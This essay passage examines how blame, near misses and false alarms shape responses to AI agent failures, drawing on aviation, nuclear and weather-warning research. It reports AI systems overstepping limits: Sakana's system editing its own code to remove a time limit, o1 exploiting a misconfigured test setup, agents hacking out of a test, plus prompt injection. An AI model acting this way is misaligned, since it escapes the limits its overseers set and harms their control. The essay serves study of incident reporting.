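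Barkett and colleagues believe theirs is the first sustained application of the concept to advanced AI development, though the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already used it in a 2025 essay about AI. His essay addressed a worry the programmer Simon Willison had about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about this weakness before it caused serious economic harm that made headlines. Organizations that give agents access to email and files, and have had no trouble so far, can easily conclude that this is safe when it may only be that nobody has attacked them yet.

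### Blaming operators and pilots

When a company blames a mistake on a person and retrains or dismisses them, managers can believe they have dealt with the cause, and the practice that led to the mistake likely continues. Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX both involved this kind of blame, but the resulting delay in fixing the underlying problem is much easier to see in Boeing's case.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, blamed the operators for cutting back the emergency cooling water. But the presidential commission found that 18 months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open and the operators had also cut back the cooling water. They discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and it suffered no damage.

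An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox recognized the danger and wrote in February 1978 that the company should give operators clearer instructions. The company had not sent any by the time of the accident, more than a year later. In a clear example of structural secrecy, operators at a second plant repeated a mistake that their supplier already knew about from the first.

Blaming the operators doesn't seem to have delayed correction much after the Three Mile Island accident. Within weeks, regulators told plants with similar reactors not to override the emergency cooling, and the commission published its broader findings in October. The harmful delay came before the accident and had little to do with blame. The accident therefore shows how incomplete an explanation "operator error" can be, but it is weak evidence that blaming operators prevents organizations from learning.

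The 737 MAX is a stronger case. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. On October 29, 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

The same plane had had the same problem the day before. That crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely, but their report to the mechanics left out important details. When Indonesian investigators published preliminary findings in November, Boeing pointed out that the earlier crew had used an existing procedure and that the investigators hadn't said whether the second crew had followed it. Boeing also said the 737 MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown. This implied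 that a competent crew could handle the fault.

The FAA had reminded pilots of the procedure in early November, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor as instructed, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand, and they switched the motor back on.

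Indonesia's final report, in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including the crew's performance and poor maintenance, but also the design of MCAS, its dependence on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. In 2020 congressional investigators blamed Boeing's management and the FAA's weak oversight. According to Barkett and colleagues, the investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers on safety concerns.

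Boeing began repairing the software within weeks of the first crash, but attributing the crash partly to the pilots made it seem reasonable to keep the planes flying in the meantime, because the temporary protection depended on pilots doing better than the Lion Air crew. The FAA also had commercial and technical reasons to hesitate, so the second crash can't be attributed to this explanation alone. An AI company could easily make the same decision. If it attributes a failure to poor supervision, it will be tempted to keep the agent running and tell people to supervise it more closely until a fix is ready.

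NASA's later history suggests that even a thorough correction can miss the routine behind an accident. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and replaced several managers. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. The cause was foam that had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had images, and the shuttles had always come back. The board that investigated Columbia drew on Vaughan's work and concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational failings behind the loss of Challenger.

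*Unsafe at any AUC* argues more broadly that people wrongly think of such disasters as freak accidents, when the hazards were well known and organizations failed to act on them. This is true of the foam and the O-rings. But NASA engineers had repeatedly responded to the O-ring problem by studying it and deciding it was acceptable, and that is harder for an outsider to recognize as neglect.

### Why near misses can reassure people

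The Lion Air crew's safe landing was a near miss that could have warned everyone that the plane had a dangerous fault, but Boeing used it to suggest that the existing procedure worked. Experiments show that near misses often reassure people.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to rate the manager of a fictional space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants, who included students and NASA employees and contractors, rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

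In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive it, using estimates of how likely the wheels were to be damaged. They were paid based on how they did. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on wheel failures, but only one group read an additional paragraph about past near misses. That group took more risk because they felt safer at the same stated odds, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less probable.

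This reaction can be partly reasonable. If someone expected a rover's wheels to break in the first storm and the rover survives 20, the wheels are probably sturdier than they thought. The mistake is to credit the wheels for what was luck, or to feel safe when the known odds haven't changed.

According to a summary on Newswise, a later series of studies found the effect in professional risk experts as well as members of the public. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss with a flood bought less insurance than those who hadn't, and some bought none. In a second scenario, those who had escaped a hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate from the next. Heinrich, Seifert and Then also cite field data on real decisions from the 1970s, which suggest that people who had avoided flood damage by luck tended to let their insurance lapse.

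The way people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect on the risks they take. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterward, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions.

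In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. She thinks they change how dangerous an event feels more than how likely it seems, so giving people a better estimate of the odds may do little to correct a false sense of security. Reminding them of the harm that nearly occurred should work better. Without such a reminder, people usually become complacent, according to an article from AIHA, an association for workplace health professionals. The article describes safety professionals as nearly alone in seeing near misses as warnings.

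Participants in these experiments mostly faced a hazard they could picture, such as a flood or a broken wheel, and decided how to protect themselves or their mission. Someone who reads about an AI agent's failure at another company usually has no such decision to make. The results therefore apply more directly to engineers and managers who must decide whether to keep an agent running.

### Wording an incident report

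Two accurate reports of the same near miss can leave readers with opposite impressions. Suppose an AI agent at an online shop deletes the live table of customer orders. The shop might report that staff restored every order within an hour and corrected the agent's permissions. Or it might report that the data survived only because an engineer happened to copy the table that morning for an unrelated test, and that the automatic backups had been failing for nine days.

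A reader of the first version learns that someone made a mistake and fixed it, and is more likely to move on because the incident is blamed on a wrong setting and did no lasting harm. The second version describes a disaster that almost happened, and a manager who read it would probably check the backups before giving any agent access to the table again. If Tinsley and colleagues' results apply here, the second version should lead to more precautions, even though the agent, the wrong permission and the outcome are the same in both. Nobody has tested this with AI incidents or examined how the wording interacts with blame.

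The second version would be misleading if the automatic backups had worked, because the shop would have been protected by design. A good report should therefore state what stopped the harm, whether anyone had put it there for that purpose, and what would have happened without it. Amazon emphasized that the Kiro outage affected only one service in one region. It would have been more useful to know whether a deliberate limit had kept the damage that small, or whether the agent's permissions would have let it delete something more important.

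A report could also state how often people had broken the same rule without harm. Challenger's engineers reported O-ring damage flight by flight, and each report could reasonably describe a problem within accepted limits. A graph of all the flights by temperature would have shown that every cool-weather launch had damaged the rings. Similarly, a company that calls one missing approval a mistake might learn more by counting all the approvals missing that year.

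### Has the public become used to AI failures?

People outside an organization can also feel reassured after a danger leaves them unharmed. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, researchers studied how residents responded to aftershock warnings. Those who had suffered little damage tended to assume that later shocks wouldn't harm them either, which *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* calls "normalization bias". Most people who read about AI failures haven't been harmed by them either. But the residents experienced the earthquake themselves, while these readers only learn of the failures from the news, so the finding shows only that desensitization is plausible.

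Since 2021, Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Their answers are the best available check on whether people have stopped noticing. The figures come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
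|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern did not fall as AI failures became more common. The share of Americans who are mainly concerned about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became widely known, and has stayed near half since, while the AI Incident Database kept adding new cases. If repeated failures had made Americans comfortable with AI, more of them should have moved to the other two answers. Instead, the share who are mainly excited has halved since 2021.

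The totals conceal a difference between age groups, however.

| Age | More concerned in 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by 12 points after 2023, while the share who were excited rose only from 7% to 8%. This is the only group whose answers look at all like desensitization, but familiarity with useful AI products could explain the drop equally well. Concern rose among people under 30, who have heard about AI failures for just as long.

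The steady total also doesn't prove that people still notice each failure, because Pew Research Center asks about AI in daily life, which includes much more than accidents. For example, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Growing worry about work could have hidden a weakening response to failures. A person can also remain concerned about AI in general but barely react to the latest story about a deleted database.

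To detect desensitization, researchers would have to measure reactions to similar failures over time. They could give participants a series of news reports about failures involving AI agents, attribute the failures to engineers for one group and to the models for another, and see whose concern fades sooner. If the reassurance argument is right, concern would fade sooner in the group told that engineers were at fault.

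Pew's next survey may still show whether a much larger failure changes opinion, because it will be the first since AI agents broke into other companies' computers. The latest one ended on June 28, 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

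## Is it crying wolf to treat deployment mistakes as evidence of dangerous AI?

People can also stop responding to AI failures because they no longer trust whoever warns about them. Suppose a bank gives an AI agent too much access, the agent deletes some records, and commentators call this a sign that AI is escaping human control. If investigators then find nothing wrong with the model, people may doubt the next warning even if it is true. This is called the cry-wolf effect. Avoiding it is a reason to blame deployers when they are at fault, and one that has nothing to do with protecting companies. People may then be more willing to listen when the problem is the model.

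The charge of crying wolf holds only if someone presents an ordinary deployment error as a sign of uncontrollable AI and later evidence shows that it wasn't one. People must also notice the correction and trust the next warning less because of it, and that warning may come from someone else.

### Accusations since 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but held back the full version because people might use it for spam or fake news. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, titled his response "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading hype and fear. OpenAI released larger versions over several months and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode is a poor example of crying wolf over deployment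 mistakes, because nothing had failed and OpenAI was guessing what people might do with the model.

By 2025 the accusations were often about motives. In October David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulations that suited it. The next month Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude in a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that people were using dubious studies to scare the public into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released several such models. In 2026, after a breach that Townhall blamed on engineers, the site complained that politicians and the media treated AI as an apocalyptic force.

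Sacks and LeCun were accusing people of something like the boy's lie about the wolf in the fable, but people can also misread an incident honestly. The clearest example involves Sakana, a Japanese startup that built an "AI scientist" to think of hypotheses about computer programs, test them and write up the results. Sakana's researchers gave the system a time limit. When it ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the limit, and some people said it had gone rogue.

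Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes a correction from Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had examined the case in depth. Sakana's system used a coding tool that shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. The error was that the program had run out of time, so the model removed the time limit. Nobody had tried to stop the system from changing its own code.

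Alexander also describes a test in which OpenAI asked its o1 model to hack into a protected file. OpenAI had set up the test wrongly, so the file was inaccessible, but the model found another badly configured part of the computer and used it to get the file. Alexander thought this wasn't really "going rogue" either, since OpenAI had told a model to hack and forgotten to say that its own testing system was off limits.

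### Why a dull explanation may not be reassuring

Alexander accepted both corrections, but they worried him. In 2010, he writes, people could easily have said that a dangerous AI would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its creators neither programmed nor wanted, and try to edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. AI systems had since done some version of each, and each time the explanation made the behavior seem boring.

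Alexander compares this to how people judge intelligence. Scientists once suggested that a computer would be truly intelligent if it could beat people at chess, but when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, everyone could see that it was only searching through moves. He concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI systems try to copy themselves across the internet and sees this as just another problem for the cybersecurity staff.

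That prediction now looks too strong, because many people were frightened when OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of a test in July 2026. But Alexander still identified a weakness in the charge of crying wolf. Koppel's explanation of why Sakana's system removed its time limit suggests that it would also remove other limits that appeared as errors, including ones meant for safety. The behavior could therefore still be dangerous even though we know how it arises. And if people correct each story separately, they may never ask whether the stories have something in common.

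Alexander doesn't claim that every alarm is justified. He says he can't call the public's indifference wrong, since nobody should have concluded that computers could think just because ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, fooled some of its users.

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, considers why people hesitate to raise an alarm. She was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AI as capable as humans, meaning no event that makes it socially acceptable to act on the danger. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did when two actors sat with them and ignored it.

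Grace thinks people rarely wait for such an alarm. Usually evidence accumulates, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to join them. For example, small groups were probably already worried about the ozone layer and investigating it when a 1976 National Academy of Sciences report supported the theory that human activity was depleting it. Bans on the chemicals responsible followed.

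If Grace is right, demanding proof before anyone speaks would silence the people who start this process. A mistaken warning also does limited damage when concern depends on many pieces of evidence. But Grace concedes that embarrassment can be useful, because it may restrain people who are too quick to demand burdensome precautions. In her example, people who notice smoke normally begin by asking whether anyone else can smell something. Someone who asks this loses little by being wrong compared with someone who shouts that the building is on fire, so her argument supports tentative early warnings better than confident ones.

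### False alarms about ice and tornadoes

Researchers know much more about false alarms in weather forecasting than in AI. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked students to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in pretend money and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

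A computer program advised most of the students, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt. The table shows the program's record and the average reactions of students who saw its advice. The numbers come from the fuller account by LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, except for the missed nights, which are calculated from the other figures and the total of 18 freezing nights. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of a group that received none.

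| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust was lowest when the program gave the most false alarms, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But the program with the fewest false alarms also missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and its advice had no more influence than no advice at all. Students made their worst decisions with the program that warned most often. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality.

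Telling students the probability of freezing helped more. Among those whose program used the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved their decisions. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment also shows that warnings can be worth following even when most of them are wrong. Advice based on the 20% threshold was the best available, although 64% of its warnings were false alarms. Following it made sense because salt was cheap compared with an icy road. To show that someone is crying wolf, critics therefore have to consider how burdensome the precaution is and how confident the warning sounded, as well as how many warnings came to nothing.

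*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analyzed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other influences, but they didn't observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, and places with more false alarms may differ in ways they didn't account for.

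If forecasters stopped giving uncertain warnings, they would also miss real tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. As a result, they gave fewer false alarms but missed more storms and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite these risks. Yet his study with Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties by about the same amount, which suggests that reducing false alarms at the expense of notice would save few lives.

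Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that those in counties with more false tornado alarms were no less likely to say they had taken protective action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. About 87% of tornado warnings in the participants' counties had been false alarms, but participants estimated the share at only 39%, and their estimates were unrelated to the true figure. After a false alarm, people reported much more relief and gratitude but no more anger.

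These were self-reports, and people may have exaggerated how carefully they responded. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier national survey in which people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms, even though they didn't know how common false alarms were. Lim and colleagues read LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, whereas LeClerc describes it as the first controlled evidence for one in weather decisions. They disagree about which comparison matters. In the experiment, a small reduction in false alarms changed nothing, but students with the highest false-alarm rate trusted the program least.

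Failing to warn can damage trust too. A study by Joseph Ripberger and others, cited by Lim and colleagues, found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond in the future. A company that wrongly blames a deployer also risks losing trust. Anthropic first described its 2026 breaches mainly as an operational failure and later reported that its models had been reckless, a correction that made the incident more worrying.

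### What applies to AI

The most important difference is that people soon learn whether a tornado came, just as LeClerc and Joslyn's students learned whether the roads had frozen. With AI, people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether a warning was false. In its report on the o1 test, OpenAI called the model's behavior benign but also said that it reflected elements of power seeking, because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. A reader who already thinks models are harmless could count that as a false alarm, while a worried reader could count it as a correct warning, and each would become more confident in their earlier view.

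Tornado warnings also come from one official source, while anyone can issue a warning about AI. In 2022 the writer of an online post urged leaders of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing good as efficiently as possible, to raise the alarm about how soon advanced AI might arrive. He soon withdrew the post, now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, and told readers to take his mistake into account when judging his future opinions. The research on weather can't show whether people would also lose trust in other writers who worry about AI, because the warnings it covers all came from a single source.

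The students also received dozens of recommendations, enough to form an impression of how often the program was wrong, but most people have heard only a few prominent warnings about AI. One famous mistaken warning could therefore have a large effect, or people could treat it as an exception. No experiment shows which is more likely.

People also don't necessarily ignore a warning when they lose trust in it. A resident of Carnation, an American town whose warning siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake, told Nautilus that she would still feel panic if it sounded but would wait to find out whether the danger was real. Waiting after a real alarm could be deadly, but after an AI failure it is often reasonable to wait a few days for an investigation, provided that someone has shut down the agent.

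### How often would an alarm be right?

Bayes' rule, which shows how much evidence should change a probability, makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose 5% of AI incidents reveal a serious problem with the model, while the rest involve only deployment mistakes or minor faults. Out of 1,000 incidents, 50 would reveal a serious problem and 950 would not. The 5% figure is invented, and nobody knows the true share.

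Imagine an analyst who is quick to raise the alarm. She flags 90% of the serious incidents but also 50% of the others, which makes 45 correct flags and 475 wrong ones. The chance that a flagged incident is serious is therefore

0.05 × 0.90 ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.50) ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

A more cautious analyst flags 30% of the serious incidents and 2% of the others. He makes 15 correct flags and 19 wrong ones, so about 44% of his flags are correct, but he misses 35 of the 50 serious incidents. The table compares these two analysts with people who don't look at the evidence.

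| Approach | Serious incidents flagged (of 50) | Other incidents flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right | Serious incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blames the deployer | 0 | 0 | No flags | 100% |
| Cautious analyst | 15 | 19 | 44% | 70% |
| Analyst quick to raise the alarm | 45 | 475 | 9% | 10% |
| Always raises the alarm | 50 | 950 | 5% | 0% |

Suppose 5% of incidents reveal a serious problem with the model. Someone who always blames the deployer and someone who always raises the alarm would each say the same thing whatever the evidence showed, so a listener learns nothing from either and should still think there is a 5% chance that a given incident is serious. But the person who always blames the deployer is right that the model has no serious problem in 950 incidents out of 1,000, and may gain a reputation for good sense. The person who always raises the alarm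 is wrong about those 950 and gains a reputation for crying wolf.

The results depend heavily on the assumed share of serious incidents. If it were 20% instead of 5%, about 31% of the alarms raised by the quick analyst would be correct, and about 79% of those raised by the cautious one. People who disagree about how dangerous models are will therefore disagree about whether the same analyst is crying wolf, even if they agree on how accurately she reads the evidence.

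The analysts can avoid both publishing every suspicion and ignoring most of the serious cases. The first could use her 520 flags to choose which incidents to investigate, without announcing that any of them shows a dangerous model. Suppose investigators then confirm 80% of the serious cases she sent them and wrongly confirm 4% of the others. They would confirm 36 serious cases and 19 others, so about 65% of their public warnings would be right. The two steps together would miss 28% of all serious incidents. Both figures are better than the cautious analyst's.

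The improvement comes from gathering more evidence, such as by rerunning the model under different conditions. Investigators would have to examine more than half of all incidents, and most of this work would find nothing serious. It is worthwhile only if the burden of an investigation is much smaller than the harm from missing a dangerous model. Deployers would also have to keep records and share them. A company that announces "user error" and closes the case prevents investigators from gathering this evidence.

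### Distraction is a different problem

Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe also argue that these warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. If they are right, treating a hospital's mistake as a sign of a future catastrophe could draw attention away from the hospital's patients.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people worry less about current harms. In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current harms. So people can probably worry about an agent's excessive permissions and the dangers of future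 models at the same time.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, points out that this finding is about individuals. One issue could still displace another within governments and funders, which have limited budgets and staff. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

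Warnings could lose credibility even if they never drew attention away from other current concerns. This cry-wolf effect happens after people decide that an earlier warning was wrong. Hoes and Gilardi's participants never learned that a headline had been mistaken, so the experiments couldn't detect a loss of trust.

Researchers could test for a crying-wolf effect by showing one group a report that an AI agent went out of control, then a correction that blames a wrong setting, and finally a warning about a different model. A second group would read a report that blamed the setting from the start, then the same warning. If the first group believed the warning less, the false alarm would have caused the difference. A third group could read a report that blamed the setting, then a correction that blamed the model. Its reaction would show whether people also stop believing companies that are too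 quick to blame deployers.

### Reporting a failure without overstating it

A report can avoid both errors by listing each contributing cause and saying how strong the evidence for it is. In Sakana's case, it could have said that the system certainly removed its own time limit and that nobody had prevented it from editing its code. It could have added that the system was probably responding to an error message, with little evidence that it wanted more resources for their own sake. Readers would learn about the missing safeguard and the model's behavior without concluding that the system had rebelled.

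The report could also say what evidence would change this assessment. For example, researchers could tell the system that the limit was deliberate and run it again. If the system still removed the limit, the error message would no longer be a good excuse. Stating this in advance would make a later revision look like a planned result rather than an embarrassing retraction.

The best evidence for giving confidence levels is LeClerc and Joslyn's finding that people made better decisions when they saw the chance of freezing as well as the advice. But forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of nights. An investigator who puts the chance of a serious model problem at 30% is judging an unusual event and may never learn the answer, so the number could seem more precise than it is. Investigators could reduce this problem by using broad categories such as "likely" and "unlikely",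 and by recording their judgments so that others can check them when more evidence appears.

Openness about mistakes may also help. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce skepticism and increase trust in both a warning and its source. An AI company could follow this advice by publishing corrections as prominently as its first explanation, whether they move blame toward the model or away from it.

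Grace suggests agreeing on measurable thresholds, and on what to do when a model crosses them, before anyone has a reason to look calm or alarmed. For example, developers and regulators could decide that a model has a serious problem if it keeps attacking a target after clear evidence that the target is real. This would partly answer Alexander's complaint that every sign of danger seems ordinary once it happens, because people would have written down their judgment beforehand. It would also discourage people from calling every wrong setting a sign of catastrophe. No direct evidence from AI incidents supports any of these practices, since the experiments on probabilities were about icy roads and the advice on openness came from research on natural hazards.
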